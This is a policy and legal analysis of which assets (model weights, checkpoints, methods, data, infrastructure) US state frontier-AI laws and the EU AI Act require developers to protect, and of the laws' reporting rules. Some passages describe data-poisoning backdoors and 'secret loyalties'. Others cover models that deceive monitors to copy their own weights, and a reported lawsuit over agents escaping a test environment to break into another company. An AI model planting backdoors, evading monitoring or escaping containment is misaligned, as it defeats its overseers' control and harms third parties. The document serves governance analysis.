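# Which assets frontier AI laws require developers to protect

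## What a frontier AI developer holds that could be stolen or damaged

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each adopted a law requiring these companies to protect certain assets against theft or tampering. The three state laws cover "unreleased model weights", the numbers that make up a model that its developer has not published for download. The EU law covers the model and its physical infrastructure.

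Thieves also have reasons to want a developer's research methods, source code, training data, passwords and customer records, and the answers its models give to paying users. The value of each depends a good deal on who steals it.

### Weights, checkpoints and derived models

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight or parameter, that sets its strength. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model". Post-training refines the base model, often by fine-tuning, which means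 further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. For instance, a developer might fine-tune a general model on radiological images.

Developers save copies of the weights during training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. The base model is one checkpoint and the finished product is another, with many more in between. Some would be more dangerous than others if stolen. Most of the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests comes after pre-training, so a stolen base model would lack it.

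A thief who copies the file containing a finished model's weights gets a working model without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to build a leading system from scratch. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory while a model is running, points out that a competitor could reuse the stolen model, fine-tune it or sell access to it at negligible marginal cost. Many safeguards are also built into the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove them and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. The developer could not recall that version, just as nobody can recall an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download).

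A stolen model's value is limited because the thief gets only the version that existed on the day of the theft, needs enough chips to run it, and will find it increasingly outdated as developers release better models.

The finished checkpoint is probably also the most exposed one. *CloakLM* notes that training tends to run on purpose-built, tightly controlled clusters, while inference (running a finished model for users) is spread across rented chips, shared data centres and many locations. During inference, the same checkpoint stays in place through millions of requests.

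A derived model is one made from another by copying, compressing, fine-tuning or distilling it. Compression usually means storing each weight with less precision, so that the model uses less memory and runs faster. A compressed or fine-tuned version has different weights from the original but keeps most of its abilities, so a thief would lose little by taking it instead.

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student learns to imitate the teacher without containing any of its weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned its V3 model on outputs from its reasoning model R1, reportedly for about $10,000, and V3 kept much of R1's ability in mathematics and coding. Other researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. These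 figures exclude the cost of pre-training the student. Distillation requires a teacher, so it cannot by itself push abilities past those of the best existing model, but it can spread existing abilities quickly. Someone who steals a distilled model typically gets something weaker than the teacher and cheaper to run.

### Methods, source code and data

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, sorts them by the stage at which they apply. Some improve training, such as a new network design or a better way to clean data. Others improve a model after pre-training, or make a finished model cheaper to run and more capable. The same secret may exist in source code, in an internal document and in a researcher's memory, which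 makes it much harder to protect than a file of weights.

A developer's methods are valuable because they save computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of roughly 2.8 a year. At that rate, a company whose methods were two years behind would need eight times the computing power to get the same result. The computing power used for training has also been growing about fivefold a year, so better methods account for a large part of progress, though not most of it.

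Anyone who can run stolen weights can use them immediately, but using a stolen method requires the chips, data and engineers to train models. A thief without these might still sell the method to someone who has them. A method also remains useful for every later model its holder trains. The RAND study gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings to make a model more helpful. A rival who had obtained it before publication would not have gained a model to deploy, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

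It is hard to predict how long an insight will give a developer an advantage. Some insights stay valuable for years, while competitors rediscover others within weeks. Someone with access to a model's weights can also learn some of the innovations behind it.

Some of these secrets are in source code, which an intruder can also use to learn how the company's systems fit together. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside audits of AI companies, notes that at least two frontier developers have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

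Training data comes from across the internet and from paid workers, and developers put a great deal of labour into filtering and labelling it. A thief saves that labour and may learn what the filters let through. Tampering is arguably the bigger worry. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers used 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off, in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those models are small by frontier standards, so the result does not settle how a frontier model would respond, but it suggests that an attacker need not control a large share of the data. An attacker also does not always need to break in, because developers collect much of their data from public websites and code repositories.

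Evaluation material consists of the test questions, scoring code and private results that a developer uses to measure what a model can do, including whether it can help with dangerous tasks. A rival could train its model on stolen questions to inflate its scores. Someone planning to tamper with a model would learn from the stolen material which behaviours the developer checks for, and so which it might miss.

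### Infrastructure, credentials and user data

Training and serving infrastructure means the computers, networks, software and accounts that a developer uses to train a model and run it for customers. Much of it belongs to cloud companies. An intruder gains computing power and, more importantly, a route to the other assets. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that a company may guard its public interface well while leaving its training systems, weight storage, experiment records and code repositories comparatively exposed, which an audit of the product alone would miss. Physical or digital access to the hardware could expose all of these at once, so the design in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) covers weights, algorithms and inference data together.

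Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that let people and programs into these systems. A thief can use them to run a model without having a copy of it. Someone with a stolen customer key can run a released model at another person's expense, and someone with an employee's login may be able to run an unreleased one. The developer can end this access by cancelling the credential, but it cannot do the same for a stolen copy of the weights. A sufficiently privileged login can also lead to all the developer's other assets. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional attack in 2028 in which foreign operatives start with the accounts of a few pre-training engineers and eventually corrupt a coding model used across the US economy.

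User data includes the questions people type, the files they upload and the model's replies. A thief gains whatever users shared, from medical worries to unreleased software. Governments are among the users. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64 percent of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week.

### Model outputs

A developer sells its model's outputs, so it cannot keep them secret as it does the weights. A single output is harmless to the developer, but a competitor who collects enough of them can distil some of the model's abilities into its own model by training on them, without breaking into the developer's systems.

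A model's outputs can also reveal its developer's methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that outsiders might partly infer a model's design from what it writes and how quickly it responds. Some training techniques don't show in the outputs, but others, such as having a model reason at length before it answers, are easy to notice once a product uses them.

### Four kinds of harm

The same asset can be harmed in several ways. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *INFOSEC*, defines information security as protection from "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction". For an AI developer's assets, these reduce to four harms that the laws treat differently.

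**Copying** information leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. The developer also has no reliable way to get every copy back. Security specialists call the unauthorised copying of data out of an organisation's systems exfiltration.

**Tampering** changes an asset so that the model behaves differently. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Ordinary performance tests have a fair chance of catching sabotage. Subversion ranges from a political slant, which standard evaluations can detect fairly easily, through backdoors to what they call secret loyalties. A model with a secret loyalty pursues the attacker's interests across many situations without needing a trigger. An attacker can alter the weights directly, or alter the data or training software so that the developer produces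 the corrupted weights itself.

**Unauthorised use** means running the model, or the machines, without permission. It fits poorly into the usual security categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Someone who logs in with a stolen password and runs an unreleased model has not copied or altered the weights, and the developer can still use them. But if that person uses the model to plan a cyberattack, the danger to other people may be much the same as if the weights had been stolen.

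**Destruction** includes deleting an asset and putting it out of action, for example by flooding a data centre with traffic. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the best-covered problem, because companies lose revenue and customers during outages. That argument is strongest for paid services, but it also applies reasonably well to the loss of an unfinished training run, where the developer bears most of the cost.

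A single intrusion can involve all four. The state laws mention modification and transfer of weights, whereas the EU requires cybersecurity in general.

### The four laws

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53), passed in 2025, was the first of the three state laws. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) share much of its text. All three place the security duty on large frontier developers, which are companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, and train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each developer must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the security of weights, among other subjects.

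The European duty, in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, applies directly to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models.

| Law | Asset named in the security duty | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Unreleased model weights | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Unreleased model weights | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
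| Illinois SB 315 | Unreleased model weights | Registration and incident reporting from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The model and its physical infrastructure | Applies since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, providers had to comply for a year before the Commission could use its enforcement powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, require providers to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, and ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market.

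In Illinois, large developers will have to register and report incidents for a year before state law requires them to describe how they protect their weights. The clause on weights is part of the framework duty, which takes effect later.

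## Unreleased model weights in the California, New York and Illinois laws

The California, New York and Illinois laws use identical words for the asset that a large frontier developer must protect. The developer's frontier AI framework must cover "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether "by internal or external parties". This is one of ten items the framework must address, and the only one that mentions cybersecurity.

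AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the California act, defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter in a frontier model" that training adjusts and that helps turn inputs into outputs. The New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly adopted the same definition. The clause does not cover source code, training data, passwords or research notes, because they are not numerical parameters. It also does not cover the weights of any model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer.

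### Whether a model sold online is "unreleased"

None of the three laws defines "unreleased", so it isn't obvious whether the term covers the weights behind the best-known AI products. OpenAI, for example, sells access to its leading models through ChatGPT and through an interface for other companies' software, but keeps the weights private.

"Unreleased" could mean "not yet launched". The clause would then protect a model during training and testing, but only until customers could use it. Some of the statutory language supports this reading. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, and the report must include "the release date of the frontier model". For a model available only through an online service, that can only be the launch date. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis from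 September, uses "released" in the same sense. It describes a duty to publish a transparency report "for each released model", although the bill attached that duty to deployment.

Alternatively, "unreleased" could mean that the developer has not given out the weights. The clause would then cover a model for as long as its weights stayed private, even if the model had been in commercial use for years. The arguments for this reading are stronger. All three laws define "deploy" as letting a third party use, modify or copy a frontier model, or combine it with other software, which plainly includes selling access online. If the drafters had meant the weights of models not yet deployed, they could have used that term, and courts generally presume that a legislature using two different words means two different things. The grammar also supports this reading slightly, because "model weight" is a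 defined term and so "unreleased" most naturally describes the weights, not the model.

The distinction was already familiar in California from the debate over SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024), an AI researcher, complained that the bill used "deploy" and "release" without defining either. Howard proposed using "release" for making weights and code available, and "deployment" for running a system that uses them. On that usage, OpenAI had deployed GPT-4o but had released few if any significant language models in years. Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 1047, also wrote SB 53, which defines only "deploy". Howard's proposal is evidence that the technical meaning was available to legislators, but not that they adopted it.

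The best argument that the clause covers models in service is its purpose. If the duty ended at launch, it would end just when a model probably becomes most exposed to theft. If "unreleased" refers to the weights, the word excludes only open-weight models, which makes sense because nobody can secure a file that anyone can download. California's act also requires courts to construe it liberally in line with its purposes, a provision the New York and Illinois acts lack.

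A court would therefore probably hold that the clause covers private weights behind a public service. But a developer that described protections only for models still in training could argue that it had complied. In New York, the office that administers the act could settle the question without a lawsuit, because it may adopt rules to implement the act. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only for "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

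Some cases would still be difficult. For example, a developer might confidentially license its weights to a business customer that runs the model on its own machines. Howard's definition counts any transmission of weights to a third party as a release, including on commercial terms. Under that definition, a single confidential licence could take the weights outside the clause, although they would be just as valuable to a thief. It seems more sensible to treat weights as released only once the public can download them.

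### Modification and transfer, by staff or outsiders

"Modification" covers an intruder altering the weights, for example to plant a backdoor. The term fits poorly when an attacker corrupts the training data, because the developer's authorised training run then produces the bad weights. "Transfer" covers copying the weights to an outside machine, and probably also an engineer moving them to a personal laptop without permission.

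The clause omits unauthorised access, use and destruction, even though the same laws define a reportable incident in terms of "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" weights. Running an unreleased model with a stolen employee login therefore falls outside the clause. Whether the clause covers destruction depends partly on the method. An attacker who encrypts the weights for ransom has arguably modified them, and perhaps so has one who deletes them, but one who cuts the power to a data centre has not.

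The clause does not mention "access", but a framework that explains how a developer prevents transfer will usually describe access controls, because most ways of preventing a copy start with limiting who can reach the file. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection paraphrases the clause as protecting model weights from "unauthorized access or modification", omitting "unreleased" and "transfer", but a staff summary cannot add a word to a statute. The clause does not require a framework to discuss running a model through its ordinary internal interface, which involves no access to the weight file.

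The word "unauthorized" lets the developer decide who has permission. If management approves sending the weights to a poorly secured business partner, the transfer is authorised and the clause does not apply.

The phrase "internal or external parties" means that a framework must cover employees as well as hackers. This matters because an employee who works with the weights every day may be able to copy them without breaking through any security. Contractors are presumably covered too, as one or the other. It is less clear whether the phrase covers an AI system that copies its own weights, because none of the laws defines "party", and the New York and Illinois definitions of "person" list only individuals and organisations. A separate framework item, on risks from a developer's internal use of its models, fits that case better, since it includes a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

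### A duty to describe, and to keep to the description

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, but none of the three laws sets a minimum level of security. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September 2025 that the California bill prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, but the laws neither name a standard nor require developers to adopt one. A company that keeps its weights on an isolated network and one that relies on ordinary office security could both comply, as long as each described its practices truthfully and followed them.

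The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have committed to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Large developers covered by the California act must now address the subject publicly. The words "comply with" also make their commitments binding. Those words were missing from the July 2025 version of the bill, which is described in an earlier analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Under the final text, the state can fine a developer for neglecting its own security commitments even if nobody has stolen anything.

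A developer that promises more exposes itself to more penalties, so a cautious legal department has a reason to promise little. A developer can also lower its commitments later if it publishes the changed framework and a justification within 30 days.

California and Illinois require a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each item, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each item. A company could describe its "approach" by stating a principle, such as restricting access to weights according to risk. "Handles" suggests a description of what the company actually does, and "in detail" would help New York's attorney general object to a single vague paragraph. California's July 2025 draft had called for "specific detail", but legislators removed the phrase. New York's stricter wording may matter less to the public than to officials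 drafting rules, because all three laws let developers redact details that would compromise their cybersecurity.

From 2028, Illinois also requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether it has complied with the framework section of the act. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail and describe any material deviation from the law. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

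An outside auditor could compare how a developer protects its weights with what it promised. But the auditor would mainly measure the developer against the developer's own framework, so a developer that kept a weak commitment would pass. California's bill once included yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before passing it.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
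| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each item | "In detail" how the developer "handles" each item | How the developer "approaches" each item |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having grounds to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having grounds to believe that one occurred |
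| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table. The penalties are small for these companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a developer that barely meets the $500 million revenue threshold. California's bill had a maximum of $10 million until shortly before it passed.

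An attorney general can also use older laws. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules. The Unfair Competition Law's penalty is only $2,500 per violation, but the state is also seeking any profits from the alleged violations and court orders to stop them. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

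### When a developer must report stolen weights

The three laws require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and all three now define the term in the same way. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
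- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

Suppose an intruder spends a month copying an unreleased model's weights out of a developer's network. The security team later finds traces of the copying. It knows the intruder has a complete copy, but not who the intruder is or what they plan to do with it.

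The developer has nothing to report because, as far as it knows, nobody has died or been hurt, even though the theft is an exfiltration and the provision on weights seems to be made for this case. A duty to report could arise later if, for example, the thief used the model to help make a pathogen and someone fell ill. But the developer would first have to learn that its model was involved. It has no logs from the thief's computers, and investigators might never connect the illness to the model.

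Nor has a catastrophic risk materialised. Under the laws, that would require more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. "Property" includes intangible property, but the loss of the weights wouldn't count even if they were worth that much, because the damage has to come from a frontier model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Here a person took the model, and the model did none of these things. A fall in the developer's share price doesn't count either.

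Even large-scale misuse of the stolen copy might not qualify. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, notes that a cyberattack directed by a human falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk, whatever its scale. If a criminal group used stolen weights in such an attack and caused $2 billion in damage but no injuries, the developer might still have nothing to report.

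A "loss of control" incident under these laws requires death or bodily injury. A developer losing control of a copy of its model is therefore not enough by itself, even if the term, which none of the laws defines, could be read to cover it.

Only the provision on deception applies before any harm occurs, and it does not cover theft by people, including those working for a foreign intelligence service. If the model itself tricked the monitoring system and copied out its own weights, the developer might have to report it within 15 days in California, or within 72 hours under the New York and Illinois acts.

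All three laws also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This does not close the gap, because the rule covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. As LawAI explains, some harm will usually have to occur before the rule applies, except in cases of deception.

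Many incidents may fall below the injury threshold. According to Xinhua, the state's suit alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of these incidents might count as deception, but loss of control without an injury does not need to be reported on its own.

California's July 2025 draft counted any unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. Legislators added the injury condition in an amendment of 5 September, a week before the Assembly passed the bill, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told the newspaper that exfiltration of weights should be "a huge, huge red flag" for the authorities. Tsalidis preferred New York's bill, which at that time covered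 some thefts before any injury. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that New York's final text instead uses California's definition.

A reasonable objection to the July draft was that "unauthorized access" could include an employee who briefly had the wrong permissions, and that many trivial reports would not help an emergency office. But legislators could have fixed this by removing "access" and keeping exfiltration. Concern about publicity is a weaker argument for the condition, since all three laws exempt incident reports from public records requests.

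Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that developers should report weight theft before harm is confirmed. A developer can see weights leave its systems but not what happens to them afterwards, so a rule that requires reporting only after confirmed harm depends on information the developer doesn't have. They compare weight theft with smallpox, which countries must report to the World Health Organization from the first case. Their proposed criteria would escalate weight theft immediately. They tested these criteria on ten AI incidents, but none was a theft of weights, so their argument about weights rests on reasoning rather than a tested case. The argument is still persuasive, because reporting matters most before a thief has used the model, and the state laws don't require it then.

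From 2027, California's emergency office will publish anonymised summaries of incident reports. Because of the injury condition, an absence of weight thefts in those summaries would be only weak evidence that none had happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

Employees may disclose somewhat more than companies must report. California protects an employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents who tells the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe in the danger, but does not have to wait for an injury. To help determine which employees are protected, the act uses a wider definition of critical safety incident than it does for company reports. The wider definition includes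 weight theft that results in "damage to, or loss of, property". LawAI suggests that this could protect a developer's information security staff. Gomez and colleagues mistakenly cite the wider definition as governing company reports.

New York might go further by regulation. Its office may consider additional reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency, and a rule requiring developers to report weight theft that causes no injury would fit that purpose. A developer could reply that the legislature deliberately made injury a condition for reporting and that an agency should not remove it.

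The reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, but only large ones face penalties for failing to report.

### Whether the other framework items reach infrastructure

The clause on weights does not itself cover training clusters, cloud accounts or monitoring software, but some of the other nine framework items might cover them indirectly.

The argument for protecting more than the weights starts from the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. A framework must describe how the developer applies mitigations to such risks. Storing a model safely means securing the machines that hold it, the accounts that control those machines and perhaps the building around them. The framework must also cover risks from internal use, including a model that circumvents oversight. A developer can hardly manage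 that risk if the model or an intruder can switch off the monitoring software. The item on standards and best practices also supports this argument, because general cybersecurity standards cover whole systems rather than single files.

California's liberal-construction provision supports this reading, and so do the practical requirements of securing weights. A developer cannot protect weights on a network it has otherwise left open, so any serious account of how it prevents their transfer will describe a good deal of infrastructure.

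The drafting history, however, supports a narrower reading. In July 2025, California's bill would have required a developer to describe its "cybersecurity practices and how the large developer secures unreleased model weights". That wording covered cybersecurity in general as well as the weights. The enacted clause covers only cybersecurity practices "to secure" those weights. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed "simplifying disclosure requirements" among the later amendments, so the drafters may have meant to simplify the sentence, not narrow it. A court would still have to apply the enacted words, and a specific item on cybersecurity makes it harder to read a broader cybersecurity duty into the general items around it. This history is weaker evidence of what the New York and Illinois laws mean, because those legislatures adopted the finished wording.

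The item on mitigation is also narrow. It covers mitigations "based on the results of assessments" of whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, so a developer that found no such capabilities would have little to describe. Even when the item applies, the risk must involve one of the three kinds of model behaviour and harm on the required scale. Theft of customer records or of an unpublished training method, or an attack that only disabled a data centre, would rarely meet that test.

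The indirect argument therefore works best for the systems that store a dangerous model or monitor its behaviour, and poorly for everything else a developer owns. Even for those systems, the developer would only have to describe its approach. To penalise a developer whose framework omits data centres, an attorney general would have to persuade a court that the omission made the framework non-compliant, even though the only item on cybersecurity is limited to weights.

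A developer's voluntary commitments are much easier to enforce. If a developer promises in its framework to secure training clusters or employee accounts, its duty to comply with the framework covers that promise, even though none of the three laws required the developer to make it.

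## Which models count: computing thresholds, copies and derived models

The state laws protect only parameters "in a frontier model", so whether the clause covers a model's weights depends on the threshold of 10^26 computing operations. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. A developer that trained a model with 9×10^25 operations does not have to describe how it secures that model's weights, however capable or secret the model is.

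### Counting the operations

Under the text from the New York State Senate, developers add up the computing power used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other ..." they make to an earlier model. California's and Illinois's texts match it on this point. Developers now use a lot of computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results, so leaving it out would have created an easy loophole.

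Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 7×10^25 operations and then uses 4×10^25 for reinforcement learning. Neither stage passes the threshold alone, but the total is 1.1×10^26, so the clause covers the finished model's weights. If the two stages use 6×10^25 and 2×10^25, the total is 8×10^25 and the clause doesn't apply, even if the second model scores higher than the first on every test.

A model can also cross the threshold after its release. If a developer releases a model trained with 8×10^25 operations and later trains it in two more rounds of 1.5×10^25 each, the second round brings the total to 1.1×10^26. The clause could then cover the updated weights but not the original ones, even though the two versions might behave almost identically.

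Distilled models are harder to classify. Suppose a developer uses the answers of a covered model (3×10^26 operations) to train a much smaller one with 5×10^24 operations. The smaller model's own total is a twentieth of the threshold, so the clause covers it only if some of the larger model's computing also counts, and none of the three laws addresses whether it does.

The clause probably doesn't cover a student model trained by distillation. It adds up changes to "a preceding foundation model", but distillation leaves the teacher unchanged, and the student has its own original training run. New York's legislators also removed a definition that named distilled models, which makes it difficult to argue that they still meant to include them. A lawyer could argue that the teacher's training counts toward the student's total anyway, because the student could not have learned what it did without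 that training and the words "shall include" may leave room for other items.

A compromise would be to count only the computing used to produce the teacher's answers. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it is trained on, while running it takes about two per parameter for each token it generates. If the teacher generates one percent as many tokens as it was trained on, producing them takes about a three-hundredth of its training computation, or 10^24 operations. The student's total rises to 6×10^24, still far below the threshold.

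The laws treat companies that fine-tune other people's models separately. Under New York's definition, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A start-up that downloads a model trained with 2×10^26 operations and adds a little training may then have a frontier model, but this does not make it a frontier developer, so it does not need a framework.

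New York also limits its act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". An unreleased model isn't on sale there, so a developer with no staff or computers in the state could argue that the act doesn't cover that model's weights. This gap is probably small in practice, since the act would apply if even a few employees worked on the model in New York.

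### Frontier models below the threshold

The threshold misses some of the most capable models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training (backslashN, 2026), so it should be close to the total that the state laws use.

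In early 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note quoted by Willison (2025). Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If the computation needed for a given level of performance still halves about every eight months, then matching a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, when the law passed in September 2025 would take a quarter as much computation by January 2027, or 2.5×10^25 operations. A fixed number of operations therefore produces a more capable model every year.

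This does not exempt Anthropic from the laws. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a single frontier model, and the definition sets no end date for that status. "Most" also suggests that a few Claude models were above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded it. This is an outsider's estimate, and Nesov's earlier estimate for another Claude series seems to have been too high. But if at least one model did exceed the threshold, Anthropic must still publish a framework and comply with it.

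The framework's clause on weights would then cover only that one model. The same is true of the duties to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, which also concern frontier models. Most of the models a large frontier developer sells could therefore fall outside all of these provisions.

The practical effect is smaller than this suggests. A developer is unlikely to build one secure system for its 1.1×10^26 model and a worse one for its 8×10^25 model, so the smaller model will usually get the same protections. But the public has no legal guarantee of this. If the company promises in its framework to protect only frontier models, an attorney general could not penalise it for leaving the others unprotected.

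Kaplan's figure is also about released models, while the state laws are about unreleased weights. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's disclosure, describes three models the company had not released. The newest, from November 2026, scored 186.3 on Anthropic's own capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. The weights of these three models are presumably among Anthropic's most valuable files, and outsiders cannot tell from the company's figures whether the clause covers them.

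A new company might eventually avoid the laws altogether by never spending more than 10^26 operations on any one model, because it would then never become a frontier developer. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a company could do this and still stay at the frontier, even if it put no limit on its internal research. An established company could not avoid the laws this way, because it would already have trained a frontier model.

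### Proposals to move the line

Before California passed SB 53, LawAI warned in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete and would need updating. Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this threshold could burden smaller developers and help their better-funded rivals (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

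Kaplan's disclosure, four days after Sacks spoke, weakens that comparison, because some frontier models used less than a tenth of 10^27 operations. The worry about small companies is partly justified, but it applies less to the security duty than to other rules, because only large frontier developers need a framework and lowering the computing threshold would not change the revenue test. Smaller developers would have to publish basic transparency reports.

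Laws can also set thresholds by spending. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that has no computing threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. That test would probably have covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But spending tests also have a problem, because the same training run costs less as chips improve.

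California's Department of Technology will have to weigh such options in its yearly recommendations on the definitions. The criteria in the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* include whether a developer can tell before training if the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A computing threshold does well on the first two. A developer plans its computing budget in advance but can measure a model's abilities only once the model exists. The threshold does badly on verification, as shown by the outside estimates that Anthropic has now said were too high. The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to change the threshold.

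### Copies, checkpoints and altered versions

An exact copy of a frontier model contains the same parameters as the original, and the clause is not limited to a particular building or network. It therefore covers copies wherever the developer keeps them, including in backups and on test machines.

A cloud company does not become a frontier developer by storing or running someone else's model, and the laws give it no duty to protect the weights. The developer still has to describe how it secures the weights against outsiders, and a description that covered only its own data centres would leave out copies that may be more exposed. For the hosted copies, it could explain, for example, that it encrypts the weights and limits what the host's employees can access. If the host then ignored its contract, the attorney general could act only against the developer.

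The same reasoning applies to a copy that a business customer holds under a confidential licence, provided the licence doesn't make the weights "released". But a company that bought a frontier model outright and had never trained one itself would not be a frontier developer, so it would have no duty to secure the model.

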